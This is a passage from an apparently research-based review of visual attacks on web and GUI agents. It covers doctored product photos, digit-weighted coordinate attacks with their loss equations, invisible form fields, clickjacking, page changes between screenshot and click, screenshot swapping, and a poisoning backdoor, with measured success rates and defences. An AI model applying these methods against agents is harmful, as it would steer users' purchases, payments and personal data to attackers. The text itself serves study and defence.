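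Chameleon, one of the earlier attacks that Han and colleagues re-tested, has this flaw. It varies the surrounding page during optimisation but always aims for the same output. (It is a different method from the image-scaling program of the same name.) Han's team gave it a fixed click as its target, and it also had to reproduce the model's whole response, not only the command. This was the attack that averaged 17.4%, and it never exceeded 12.5% on new page arrangements.

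WebMirage avoids this flaw by averaging over simulated pages, each with its own numbering. To build them, it finds positions on a real page that hold the same kind of item at a similar size, such as the cells of a product grid, then puts the attacker's photo in one and random rival photos in the others. To work across many such pages, the photo has to be one the model recognises wherever it appears.

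Even when WebMirage tried to reproduce the model's full response, the browser clicked the attacker's item 70.4% of the time. Targeting only the few tokens that the software executes raised the rate to 91.9%. The tests covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a replica shop, and the rate ranged from 85.4% to 96.2% across four agent set-ups.

The 91.9% rate comes from page arrangements that the optimisation had already covered. With new arrangements on the public sites, the rate for individual models ranged from 60.9% (home services) to 95.1% (retail). Han and colleagues also studied 420 retail tasks with four suitable products each. The rate averaged 80.0% when they moved the photo to three new positions and changed the competing products. Rewording the user's request had little effect. When the user wanted something else, WebMirage made the agent click the photo only 1.8% to 3.0% of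 the time, so an attacked agent would usually behave normally on unrelated tasks.

### What stops a doctored photo?

Defences that look for instructions or dangerous actions barely affect these attacks. Han and colleagues found that WebMirage succeeded 91.9% of the time without a defence, 86.5% with WebSentinel, which detects injected text, and 91.9% with WebGuard, which assesses whether an action is risky. Buying a mug isn't risky when the user asked for one, so WebGuard has nothing to flag. A check that compares separately written captions with the model's own reading of the images left the rate at 90.5%.

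Cleaning the images helps more, but it also reduces accuracy. JPEG compression cut WebMirage's success rate to 75.2%, and the agent still completed 89.3% of the tasks it had completed without compression. Heavy random noise cut the rate to 45.7%, but the agent could then do only 58.5% of its ordinary tasks. Blurring didn't reduce accuracy, but it left the rate at 82.5%. These results favour the defender because the attacker hadn't prepared for any of the treatments. When Seip and Hein included compression in their optimisation, PRAC recovered much of the success it had lost to compression.

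A neutral prompt asking the agent to reconsider its choice reduced PRAC's success rate from 93.3% to 66.6% on Qwen3-VL, but by only 0.2 points on GLM-4.6V. Prompting models to prioritize the user's instructions over page content had little effect on any of them, as expected when the photo contains no instructions.

To defend against WebMirage specifically, Han and colleagues also replaced each candidate's label with a random six-character code at every step. The attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7% on retail tasks, but the agent's accuracy on clean pages fell from 100% to 15.9%, so the defence worked mostly by stopping the agent from choosing properly. Training models to handle random codes might restore their accuracy, but it might also make the attack work again.

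The most effective defence in any of the studies, Qian and Kang's Verify-then-Act, requires a separate check outside the model that the chosen product meets the user's constraints before the agent proceeds. It cut PriceBlind's success rate from 82% to 12%, but accuracy on clean pages also fell from 96% to 88%. The check works because ordinary software can compare prices, but it can't verify a subjective request such as "a nice mug".

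### What could a real seller do?

The attacks need different things from the seller. The table compares them, using each study's own measure of success.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Test | Attacker's item chosen | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a luxury product | Public image encoders | Hand-picked product photos | No rate measured | Models chose the better product |
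| TRAP | Rivals' images and answers from the target model | Everyday photos | 100% claimed, 17.6% in a re-test | 20.7% in the re-test |
| CPS, photo and text | The users' requests and answers from the target agent | 8 products | 21% to 71% | 12.5% by chance |
| PriceBlind | The weights and the page layout | 2 products | 79% to 82% | 4% |
| PriceBlind, transferred | Weights of similar models and the page layout | 2 products | 35% to 41% | 2% |
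| PRAC | The weights and the style of the page | 5 products | 83.7% | 20.7% |
| WebMirage | The weights and the agent's code | Public sites and a replica shop | 91.9% | 0% by design |

A seller could run PRAC or WebMirage against an agent built on an open model, because neither requires control over the page or knowledge of where the photo will appear. The seller would have to guess which model customers' agents use, though optimising for several models at once makes a wrong guess less likely. Against a closed model, the luxury match and CPS are the attacks that need only the access a seller could realistically have. Sellers can edit their own descriptions and test changes on a commercial model in a mock shop. Most of the measured gain from these two attacks comes from the words, and honest sellers also rewrite descriptions to appeal to buyers.

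None of the researchers put a doctored photo on a live marketplace. Han and colleagues swapped the images inside their own browser while the agent visited real sites, partly to avoid harming customers, and the other studies used mock shops or prepared screenshots. Marketplaces usually resize and recompress sellers' photos, which would weaken an attack that didn't allow for it. But a seller can test dozens of versions privately and upload only the best one, so a method's average success rate understates what a patient seller could achieve.

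A seller can also benefit from a selection rate far below 90%. If the effect held up in a real shop, the photo-only change that raised GPT-4.1's selection rate from 11.8% to 18.8% would mean about 60% more sales to customers who use that agent. Each customer would have little reason to complain, since the product would still fit the request.

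## How do attacks move the point where an agent clicks?

An attacker can change where an agent clicks, without changing which item it chooses, by altering the screenshot until the model outputs different coordinates. A doctored product photo instead changes the choice of item. Moving the click works well for an attacker who has the model's weights and can change every pixel on the screen, and much less well for anyone else.

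### Coordinates written as text

Many GUI grounding models write an element's location as ordinary text, one digit at a time. The open model UGround writes a point such as (512, 340), with each axis scaled from 0 to 1,000 whatever the screen size. OS-Atlas, another open model, writes the corners of a box, and the software clicks its centre.

Each digit in a coordinate counts for ten times as much as the one after it. If the correct horizontal position is 512 on a scale of 0 to 1,000, the click lands 983 pixels from the left edge of a screen 1,920 pixels wide.

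| Model writes | Digit changed | Click moves by |
|---|---|---|
| 612 | First | 192 pixels |
| 522 | Second | 19 pixels |
| 519 | Third | 13 pixels |
| 513 | Third | 2 pixels |

If the button is 100 pixels wide and the agent aims at its centre, only the change to the first digit makes the click miss.

The log-probability loss on tokens, which attackers also use to force whole commands, doesn't measure how far a click moves. Halving the probability of a coordinate's correct digit adds 0.69 to the loss whether the digit is the first or the last. An attacker who maximises this loss may therefore cause the model to write 519 instead of 512 and still click the button.

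Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, compared the digits of click coordinates in models that were not under attack. They calculated each model's uncertainty about each digit and measured how well it separated wrong clicks from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Uncertainty about the first digit scored 0.82, the second 0.77 and the third 0.65. In one correct click, the model was almost certain of the first digit but gave nearly equal probability to all ten values of the last.

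### The 2025 robustness study

In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) tested UGround, OS-Atlas and an older model, SeeClick, each with about 7 billion parameters. They used ScreenSpot-v2, a set of screenshots from phones, desktops and websites, each with a description of one element to find. An answer is correct if the point the model gives falls inside that element's box.

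The low-resolution condition limited each screenshot to about 200,000 pixels, roughly a fifth of the pixels in a 1280 by 720 screen. The table's platform columns show accuracy without an attack, first for text elements and then for icons. All figures are percentages.

| Model and resolution | Phone | Desktop | Web | Average accuracy | Correct answers lost to untargeted attack | Answers moved to the attacker's spot |
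|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGround, high | 96 / 84 | 95 / 76 | 92 / 78 | 86.8 | 41.3 | 9.9 |
| OS-Atlas, high | 94 / 73 | 93 / 66 | 89 / 78 | 82.3 | 59.0 | 0.4 |
| UGround, low | 94 / 70 | 85 / 55 | 66 / 51 | 70.2 | 70.9 | 23.3 |
| OS-Atlas, low | 72 / 41 | 48 / 26 | 43 / 37 | 44.9 | 63.4 | 3.7 |
| SeeClick, low | 79 / 49 | 73 / 29 | 60 / 23 | 52.1 | 72.7 | 76.3 |

Zhao and colleagues found that natural noise did little damage. They tried random noise, blur, colour changes and contrast changes, and the largest drop was about 5%, for OS-Atlas under blur. At low resolution, however, UGround dropped 17 points and OS-Atlas dropped 37.

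The untargeted attack only tries to cause a wrong answer. It changes the screenshot, within a budget of 16/255, to move the output of the model's image encoder as far as possible from the original. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not those of the language model. At high resolution, the attack was least effective on phone screens. On UGround, it removed 23% of the correct answers for phone text and 66% for desktop icons.

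The targeted attack tries to move the answer to a chosen spot, in this case an area in the top-left corner covering 0.04% of the image, or about 26 by 14 pixels on a 1280 by 720 screenshot. It uses the full model and the ordinary token loss. It worked well on SeeClick but almost never on OS-Atlas, and the researchers suggest this may be because a box is harder to force than a point. The low success rates are due in large part to the loss, so these results exaggerate how much harder it is to redirect a click than to cause a miss.

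### MissClick

Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, build the value of each digit into the attack. They feed the model a reference answer and read the probability $p_j(v)$ that it gives to each value $v$ from 0 to 9 at position $j$. Averaging the values gives an expected digit, and combining the expected digits gives a soft coordinate:

$$\tilde d_j=\sum_{v=0}^{9} v\,p_j(v),\qquad \tilde c=\sum_{j=1}^{m} 10^{\,m-j}\,\tilde d_j$$

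Here $m$ is the number of digits. Suppose the correct answer is 512 and the attack shifts 40% of the first digit's probability from 5 to 8. This raises the expected first digit to 6.2 and the soft coordinate to 632. The same shift on the last digit, from 2 to 5, raises the soft coordinate to only 513.2. The untargeted version, MissClick-U, maximises the squared distance between the soft click and the correct one, so changing the first digit increases its objective most.

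Soft coordinates are a poor guide to where a redirected click will land, because the model writes its most probable digit, not the average. Suppose the attacker wants a 5 and the model gives 48% to 1, 16% to 8 and 36% to 9. The average is exactly 5, but the model writes 1. The targeted version, MissClick-T, therefore raises the probability of each digit $d_j$ the attacker wants, weighted by its place:

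$$L_T=-\frac{\sum_{j} 10^{\,m-j}\log p_j(d_j)}{\sum_{j} 10^{\,m-j}}$$

The sums run over all the numbers in the answer. In a three-digit number, the first digit gets 90% of the weight. One remaining weakness is that the loss heavily penalises 499 when the target is 500, and vice versa, because the two numbers share no digits even though they are neighbours on the screen.

Ran and Zhao tested both versions on OS-Atlas and UGround with ScreenSpot-v2, using a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 100 steps of PGD. They kept only the tasks that each model got right without an attack. The targeted attack aimed for a randomly chosen element elsewhere on the same screen. An untargeted attack succeeded if the parsed coordinates fell outside the correct element, and a targeted attack succeeded if they fell inside the attacker's chosen element. Ran and Zhao did not execute the clicks. The table gives success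 rates in per cent for different objectives under the same settings.

| What the attack optimises | Miss, OS-Atlas | Miss, UGround | Redirect, OS-Atlas | Redirect, UGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder's output | 58.5 | 42.2 | – | – |
| Every token of the answer | 37.9 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| Digits only, equal weights | 43.9 | 27.0 | 35.2 | 50.7 |
| Digits weighted by place (MissClick-T) | 62.7 | 53.9 | 44.9 | 62.7 |
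| Soft-coordinate distance (MissClick-U) | 75.1 | 72.9 | 15.7 | 27.6 |

Most of the gain in redirection comes from targeting only the digits, much as WebMirage improved by targeting only the tokens that the browser executes. Weighting the digits by place value added another 10 to 12 points. The encoder attack's results are within about a point of those that Zhao and colleagues reported for these models.

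The attack also works with smaller perturbations. At 4/255, on samples of 300 tasks, MissClick-U caused a miss about 54% of the time on both models, and MissClick-T redirected 25% of clicks on OS-Atlas and 35% on UGround. Target size made little difference. The hit rate for the smallest and largest quarters of targets was 60% and 67% on UGround, and 47% and 46% on OS-Atlas. Distance mattered more, with the hit rate falling to 52% on UGround and 32% on OS-Atlas for the farthest quarter.

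OS-Atlas probably resists redirection better than UGround because it has to write four numbers instead of two, and an early digit that differs from the attacker's can change the digits that follow. When Ran and Zhao supplied the attacker's earlier digits, OS-Atlas's first choice for the hundreds digit was the attacker's 96% of the time. When the model wrote the whole answer itself, its hundreds digits matched the attacker's only 58% of the time. For UGround, the figures were 90% and 77%.

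### Is redirecting a click much harder than causing a miss?

When an attacker has the model's weights, uses the right objective and controls the whole screenshot, moving a click to a chosen element is only moderately harder than making it miss the correct one. On UGround, MissClick caused a miss in 73% of tasks and moved the click to the chosen element in 63%. The gap was wider on OS-Atlas, where the rates were 75% and 45%.

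An attack's success rate depends partly on its target. *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, tested attacks on ordinary photographs. An attack meant to move every answer to one fixed box covering 4% of the picture succeeded 62% of the time, while one that had to swap the locations of objects in the picture succeeded 30% of the time.

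Redirection is much more fragile, though. Images made for OS-Atlas redirected UGround's clicks 3.4% of the time, and images made for UGround redirected OS-Atlas's 8.7% of the time, even though both models derive from Qwen2-VL. Misses transferred better, at 17% and 39% respectively, and images made for UGround with the simpler encoder attack made OS-Atlas miss 55% of the time. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut redirection to below 5% and misses to 13–21%. As with PRAC, an attacker who prepared for these treatments would probably do better.

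### What the attacker has to control

MissClick needs the model's weights, the exact task description and control of the whole screenshot. A site owner can change the whole page, as in WebInject, but still has to guess the user's request. They can also get the same click more easily by swapping the labels on two buttons. The main advantage of a perturbation is that the page looks normal to human visitors and reviewers.

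Neither Zhao's study nor Ran's tested an attacker who controls only part of the screen. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Chameleon attack, treats this kind of attacker as the realistic one. PRAC, the attention attack on shopping agents, shows that a seller's photo can draw a click towards itself, but the grounding studies don't measure whether a picture in one corner can send the click to a "Confirm" button elsewhere. Patches that force whole commands suggest that this is possible in principle.

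An attacker without access to the model's weights can still move the click by adding decoy icons to the screen. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) pasted harmless, ordinary icons onto screenshots. They gave a language model the task and the correct element, and it proposed which icons to add and where. Software then fetched matching icons from a large library. The researchers excluded icons that covered much of the correct element or looked too much like it. If the agent still clicked correctly, the program kept the most promising version and added more icons, for up to five rounds of three attempts each.

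Icons tuned on an open model made Claude Sonnet 4.6 miss its target in 22% of tasks, compared with about 3% for randomly placed icons. Claude clicked one of the added icons in 15% of tasks. Two open models, GUI-Owl-7B and OpenCUA-7B, missed in about 52%. The attack counted as successful on a task if any attempt caused a miss, so the rate for a single doctored screen is lower, at 7% for Claude after one round. The attacker must be able to draw next to the correct button, which a site owner or a malicious overlay app can do but a seller usually can't.

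An attacker who can poison the model's training data needs to control only a small part of the screen. *VisualTrap* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes the poisoned model click on a small patch of noise whenever one appears.

### What a missed click costs

Accuracy figures count all wrong clicks the same, though a click on an empty margin may do nothing and a click on the neighbouring button may send money. In one example from *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user wants "Review details" on an invoice and the button beside it is "Pay now". *ConClick* tested ten grounding models on five sets of screenshots, with no attack present. Between 74% and 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element, compared with a typical 23% to 39% if they had fallen at random. In 55% to 79% of cases where at least two models were wrong, two or more chose the same wrong element.

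Attacks may not follow the same pattern as these ordinary errors. Ran and Zhao don't report what MissClick-U's misses hit, and an objective that rewards distance could send many clicks to blank parts of the screen. Redirected clicks always land on a real element because researchers choose one as the target.

The distance a click moves is a poor measure of harm because delete and payment buttons often sit beside harmless ones. A shift of 50 to 100 pixels can be enough to hit the wrong button, and may require changing only the second digit of a coordinate. In the 512 example, changing the number to 562 moves the click by 96 pixels. Li and colleagues found that when the click and the centre of the correct element shared a first digit, uncertainty about the second digit was usually the best sign of an error.

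Some mistakes only end the task. *SHIELDA* (2025), a study of how agents fail, describes a GPT-4V agent on a shopping site that clicked a "favorite" icon near the picture it wanted and could not recover. Other mistakes are more serious, because an agent can't undo a payment by trying again. *SafeGround* (2026) proposes sampling several clicks for each step and accepting the result only if the uncertainty is below a threshold set in advance. Li and colleagues' digit-weighted score serves the same purpose with a single run of the model.

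Either method may miss an attack. When MissClick-T succeeded, the median probability the model assigned to the attacker's digits, weighted by place, was about 93%. Because the model was confident in the wrong coordinates, a threshold set on ordinary mistakes could let such a click through.

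## What happens when the screenshot and the real page disagree?

When the screenshot and the real page disagree, an agent can type into a field nobody can see or click a button that has already moved. The disagreement takes one of three forms. Something may exist in the page's code but not in the picture, such as a transparent form field. Something may exist in the picture but not in the code, such as words inside a photo. Or the page may change after the screenshot and before the click. (Images that reveal text when software shrinks them are a related problem, but there two copies of the same picture disagree.)

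Harmless pages also differ from their screenshots, so a mismatch created by an attacker doesn't stand out. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) includes 80 tasks built around such differences in a customer-management program. In some tasks, the agent needs information that exists only as styling or an icon. In others, the information appears only in labels for screen readers.

### Form fields that nobody can see

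The Environmental Injection Attack (EIA) adds invisible form fields to a web page. Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *EIA*, assume that the attacker controls the site's code, either as a dishonest developer or through a contaminated software library that an honest developer uses. The attacker doesn't know what the user has asked for. (Liao also led the later RedTeamCUA study.)

The attack targeted SeeAct, which first describes its next action, such as typing the recipient's name, from the screenshot alone. It then receives the page's code and matches the description to a page element. In the most effective version of the attack, the attacker copies the real name field, makes the copy fully transparent and labels it as the correct place for the name. The screenshot hardly changes, so the agent still describes the right action, but it may match that action to the copy. If it does, a script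 sends the text to the attacker one second after the typing stops and deletes the copy, and the agent carries on with the task.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 177 steps from saved copies of real websites. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4V (2023) typed the right personal data into the hidden field in up to 70% of steps. Without an attack, it completed 78% of the steps correctly. The attack worked best when the hidden field sat directly above the real field it copied in the code, and succeeded only 4% of the time when it was at the bottom of the page. Warning the agent in its system prompt made almost no difference, and the malware scanner VirusTotal flagged none of the altered pages.

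The 70% figure overstates what the attacker gains. Someone who controls a site's code can already collect whatever visitors type into its real forms, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary malicious script can't collect the user's full request to the agent, which may include travel dates and other details that the user never meant to give the site. The invisible version of the attack never obtained the full request, because SeeAct uses the screenshot to decide what to type, and the hidden instruction doesn't appear there. When the researchers raised the field's opacity to 20%, the attack succeeded in up to 16% of steps with GPT-4V but never with the two open models.

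An agent's software could discard every element with zero opacity, but that would break many legitimate pages, because designers often make menus and buttons transparent at first and fade them in.

### Clickjacking

A hidden element can also receive a click that the agent meant for a visible one. Web security researchers call this clickjacking, and attackers used it on people long before agents existed. Jones and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's Operator with a mock blog page whose only visible control was a button labelled "Enter the blog". They aligned the button exactly with a hidden payment form from a different website. When the user asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post, it clicked the button without asking for confirmation, and the click submitted the simulated payment in the user's logged-in session.

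Jones and colleagues describe this as a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which the page changes after the agent looks at it. But the overlay they describe was in place from the start, so a faster agent would have made the same mistake. The test shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it works. OpenAI has since added mitigations. The researchers say similar attacks worked on several other agents, which they don't name.

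They recommend that the software check, at the moment of the click, that the element receiving it does what its visible label suggests. They also recommend requiring the user to log in again before a payment, which would have stopped this attack even if the agent had noticed nothing.

### Content that exists only as pixels

Text inside a photo usually does not appear in the page's code. The same is true of anything an application draws on a canvas, an area of the page that the browser stores as pixels. Filters and agents that read only the code therefore miss an instruction inside an advert's picture.

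Because an agent has to click at coordinates on a canvas, it is also more exposed there when the page moves.

### The page changes before the click

A web page can change while the model is deciding what to do. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the Jiang group that designed the CPS shopping attack) describes a case on the Forbes homepage where an advert loads late and covers part of the article that the agent meant to click. A person would see the advert appear and stop, but the agent has already chosen where to click, so it clicks the advert.

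Jiang and colleagues define the vulnerability with two conditions:

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

Here $s_c$ is the state of the page when the agent takes the screenshot, $s_u$ is its state when the agent acts, and $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. Suppose an agent decides to click at (824, 776), where a shop has an "Add to basket" button. If a newsletter pop-up then puts a "Subscribe" button at that point, the same click refers to "Subscribe". If only the clock in the corner changes, the click still refers to "Add to basket", so the second condition fails and no harm follows.

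Operating systems have long had the same problem with files. An attacker can swap a file after a program checks its permissions but before the program opens it. The usual fix is to combine the check and the use into a single step, but browsers don't give outside software a way to do this.

The gap between screenshot and action is long enough to exploit easily. Jiang and colleagues estimate 10 to 15 seconds of planning per action in their tests. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured a mean gap of 6.5 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 over ten tasks, ranging from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. When a model returns several actions from one screenshot, the gap is presumably longer for the later ones.

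Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb, a benchmark of nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule, and added five real websites. They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases, which cover three forms of change.

| Form of change | Example | Agents that failed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link the agent is about to click | 7 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 |
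| Expiry | A one-time login code stops working before the agent submits it | 10 |

Each agent either failed every case of a given form or passed every one. The three agents that resisted layout changes, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, pick an element from the page's code, so their clicks follow it when the layout shifts. If the element has gone, the action usually fails. The other seven click at coordinates. One of them, Midscene, also reads the page's code, so reading the code doesn't help if the agent still clicks at coordinates.

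Choosing page elements doesn't protect the agent from data changes, because it can click the right "Buy" button after the price has changed. Expired codes fit the definition less well, since the agent enters the code in the right box. The login then fails, or the agent keeps retrying without getting in.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. In one real-site case, the agent had to report Apple's share price from Yahoo Finance, and an outdated figure counted as a failure, although any report of a live price is a few seconds old. In the ticket case, the checkout page didn't display the new price, so the agent had no later chance to notice it. The benchmark stops at the first wrong step and doesn't measure what an attacker could do next.

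### Checking again just before the click

Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, monitors the page while the model plans. It uses two tools built into browsers. MutationObserver records changes to the page structure, such as new elements, altered text or a disabled button, and ResizeObserver records elements that change size. Just before the click, the software checks both logs. If they are empty, it clicks. Otherwise, it cancels the click and alerts the user.

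The researchers added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times, and no attack worked. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Telling the agent in its prompt to be careful about page updates had no measurable effect, because the agent still acted on an old screenshot.

About 0.13 seconds still pass between the check and the click. An attacker can try to change the page in that time, but has to guess when the model will finish planning. If planning is equally likely to end at any moment between 10 and 15 seconds, the best guess has a 0.13/5, or 2.6%, chance of success. In 1,000 real trials of each attack, changing the page after exactly 13 seconds succeeded twice, and changing it at a random time succeeded three times. Those rates are about a tenth of the prediction, perhaps because real planning times vary more than assumed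 here.

These results measure how many attacks were prevented but not how many tasks were finished, so an agent that never clicked anything would score just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshing adverts and live widgets can trigger the alert on harmless pages, but they don't report how often. On a page like Yahoo Finance, where the price changes every few seconds, the agent might never click. The monitor also can't inspect frames from other domains, where adverts usually load, and it can miss changes to a canvas because redrawing one leaves the page structure unchanged.

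Browser makers could solve the problem more completely. Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent briefly freeze part of a page, or submit a click that goes through only if, for example, the same button is still in the same place. The browser would check the condition and click in a single step.

### When hostile software is already on the computer

Xu's study of desktop agents assumes a much stronger attacker, whose code already runs in the user's session, for example because the user installed a malicious app or browser extension. The code has only the user's ordinary privileges and can't alter the agent. Even so, the success rates are for attacks on a computer that is already compromised.

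In each attack, the malicious program waited one second after the agent's screenshot and then changed the screen. The agent was usually trying to click "Place Order" on a test checkout page. The table gives the percentage of clicks that reached the attacker, and the results after Xu added a defence that takes a second screenshot just before the click.

| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus | Stopped by the second screenshot |
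|---|---|---|---|---|
| A window fills the whole screen | 66.7 | 100 | 100 | All but one trial |
| A hidden window rises over the button | 100 | 57.8 | 0 | All trials |
| A transparent layer covers the web page | 100 | 91.1 | 100 | Almost none |

How well the hidden window works depends on where the attacker places it. Xu placed it where Claude usually clicks. GPT-4o clicks about 50 pixels lower and often missed the window, and Qwen's clicks fell 5 to 20 pixels below the window's edge. An attacker who knew which model the agent used could move the window to match.

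The second screenshot doesn't reveal the transparent layer because the page looks the same in both screenshots. The layer takes the click and sends the order form to the attacker's address, while the agent reports that it clicked "Place Order". Xu suggests checking the page structure as well, but didn't test this. Jiang's monitor might also miss the attack, because the layer was already in the page and a style change was enough to switch it on. Jiang and colleagues don't list inline styles among the attributes they monitor.

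Xu's defence compares a 160-pixel square around the target in the screenshot with the same area of the live screen, and cancels the click if they differ too much. It also cancels if more than 0.2% of the rest of the screen changes. On a 1920 by 1080 display, that is about 4,100 pixels, or a 64 by 64 square, so a single animated advert could cancel a click. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but calibrated the thresholds on a clean desktop, and 30 trials are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 10%.

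### The visual confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that act on a false picture of the screen. (This is a different group from the Liu team behind AgentHijack.) In the paper's definition, the agent means to click one element, but its coordinates fall on another. This can happen when the agent mislocates the button, someone alters the screenshot, or the screen changes before the click.

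The ScreenSwap attack alters the screenshot before it reaches the model. On a mock security dashboard, it swaps the images of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials". A model trying to acknowledge an alert would then click the admin button. The swap takes eight lines of code and leaves no visual trace, because both buttons are genuine images from the same program.

The demonstration didn't include a model. A script swapped the images and clicked where a model would presumably have clicked, and the real dashboard opened the dialog for resetting credentials. The attack also requires control of the software that passes screenshots to the model and sends its clicks. An attacker with that control could click the admin button directly. ScreenSwap adds concealment, since the log contains an ordinary click and a screenshot that appears to justify it. An investigator would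 need a separate copy of the real screen to find the discrepancy.

Liu and colleagues defend the agent with a guard that runs outside it and checks each click. The guard crops the picture around the click and compares it with stored examples of permitted and forbidden buttons. It also compares the agent's stated reason with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. The guard blocks the click if either comparison finds a problem, and takes about 14 milliseconds.

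| Test | Bad clicks blocked | Good clicks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer tasks | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| 1,040 clicks on screenshots of professional software | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| 20 scenarios with identical-looking buttons, picture check only | 0% | 100% |
| The same 20 scenarios, both checks | 100% | 100% |

Each check catches errors that the other misses. A grey "Send" button looks the same whether the message is a weekly report or stolen passwords, so only the text check, which reads the agent's stated reason, can tell them apart. But an agent that has misread the screen gives an innocent reason, so only the picture check can catch its mistake. On the dashboard, the agent said it was acknowledging an alert, but its click landed on the admin button. The text check passed the click and the picture check blocked it. The picture must come from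 the real display, because the admin button looks harmless in the doctored screenshot.

The score on identical buttons was perfect partly because the dangerous reasons in the test were openly criminal. An agent deceived by a web page would more likely describe the action as routine. Six of the seven OS-Harm catches also happened because the button itself looked dangerous, not because the guard detected a mismatch.

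The guard also allows too few good clicks, 88.8%, for unattended work. If errors were independent, an agent that made 20 correct clicks would avoid interruption only about 9% of the time. The guard also needs examples from the software it protects. When Liu and colleagues used text examples from a different benchmark, it blocked every harmless instruction.

### Does comparing the picture with the code help?

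The obvious remedy is for the agent to read both the screenshot and the page's code and stop when they disagree. This would catch EIA's transparent field, which has no visible counterpart. It could also catch the transparent layer in Xu's test if the software queried the browser, just before the click, for the top element at the click location. The query would return the layer instead of the "Place Order" button. A check at the time of the screenshot would miss the layer, which wasn't active yet. Some isolation designs, which separate an agent's planning from the content it reads, include similar consistency checks.

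An agent that reads both the screenshot and the page's code without comparing them gives the attacker a second way in. SeeAct had a clean screenshot and a correct plan, but EIA still reached it through the code. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) report in *DoomArena*, a framework for testing agents' security, that several attacks on one agent often work better together, although that finding isn't specific to combining attacks through screenshots and code.

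A strict comparison would also stop agents on ordinary pages. Many contain text for screen readers only, menus that haven't faded in yet, and icons with no written label. Payment boxes and adverts often sit in frames from other domains, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. If an agent clicked on one, the check could show only that a frame would receive the click, which is true of both clickjacking pages and legitimate checkouts. None of these studies measured how often a comparison would stop an agent unnecessarily.

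The screenshot and the code can also agree and both be misleading, because the same person often controls both. A hostile site can display a fake dialog box and describe it accurately in the code. When a price changes, the screenshot and the code change together, so it is more useful to compare the price the agent read with the price at the moment of payment. There is nothing independent to check a doctored product photo against, because the only code beside it is the title and description that the same seller wrote.

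## Do captioners, text readers and self-checks protect an agent or expose it?

Captioners, text readers and self-checks can protect an agent or expose it, depending mainly on whether the attacker controls what they read. A checker with independent evidence blocks some attacks, but one that reads the same doctored picture as the rest of the agent can make attacks succeed more often. The most careful measurements date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated them with current models.

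### Agents made of several parts

Many agents are compound, meaning several models pass results to one another. A captioner writes a short description of each picture on the page. A text reader, or optical character recognition (OCR) model, turns the words on the screen into text. The planner, usually a large VLM, receives these results, often with the screenshot, and chooses the next action.

Some agents also check their own work. In a reflection design, an evaluator model reads the record of the whole attempt and judges whether the agent did what the user asked. If it rejects the attempt, it writes a note about what went wrong, which the planner uses to try again. In tree search, the planner proposes several actions at each step, a model called the value function scores them, and the software carries out the highest-scoring one.

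Developers add captioners, text readers and self-checks because they help agents finish more ordinary tasks. But a captioner or text reader is often a small model with public weights, so an attacker can use its gradients to craft adversarial images even when the planner is a closed model.

### 200 hostile tasks

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, built VisualWebArena-Adv, a set of 200 adversarial tasks on VisualWebArena's replica classifieds, forum and shopping sites. For each one, they took an ordinary task that a leading agent of the time could finish, picked a picture or piece of text the agent had seen along the way, and gave the attacker a goal that conflicted with the user's. Some goals were to make the agent believe something false about an item, such as its colour, price or seller. Others were to make it act, such as by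 adding the item to the basket or leaving a comment.

The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can change only their own listing or post, either by adding one piece of text or by altering one picture within a budget of 16/256. The picture covers less than 5% of the pixels in the screenshot. Scripts check the final state of the site or the agent's answer, so the success rates count final effects. Each run starts on the hostile page, so the rates apply only to agents that have already reached it.

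### Two attacks on a picture

In the captioner attack, the attacker runs PGD on the picture until the captioner writes text the attacker chose. This is the same method that forces commands, but it is much easier here because the captioner describes one picture at a time, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the user's request or the rest of the page. In 92% of cases, the caption that reached the planner carried the attacker's message, even though many of the messages were nothing like captions, such as instructions or false claims about an item's price.

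The CLIP attack is for agents with no open component. It pushes the picture towards a description the attacker wants, $z$, such as "a white cellphone", and away from a description of what it really shows, $z^-$, such as "a black cellphone":

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,g_i(z)\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,g_i(z^-)\big)\Big]$$

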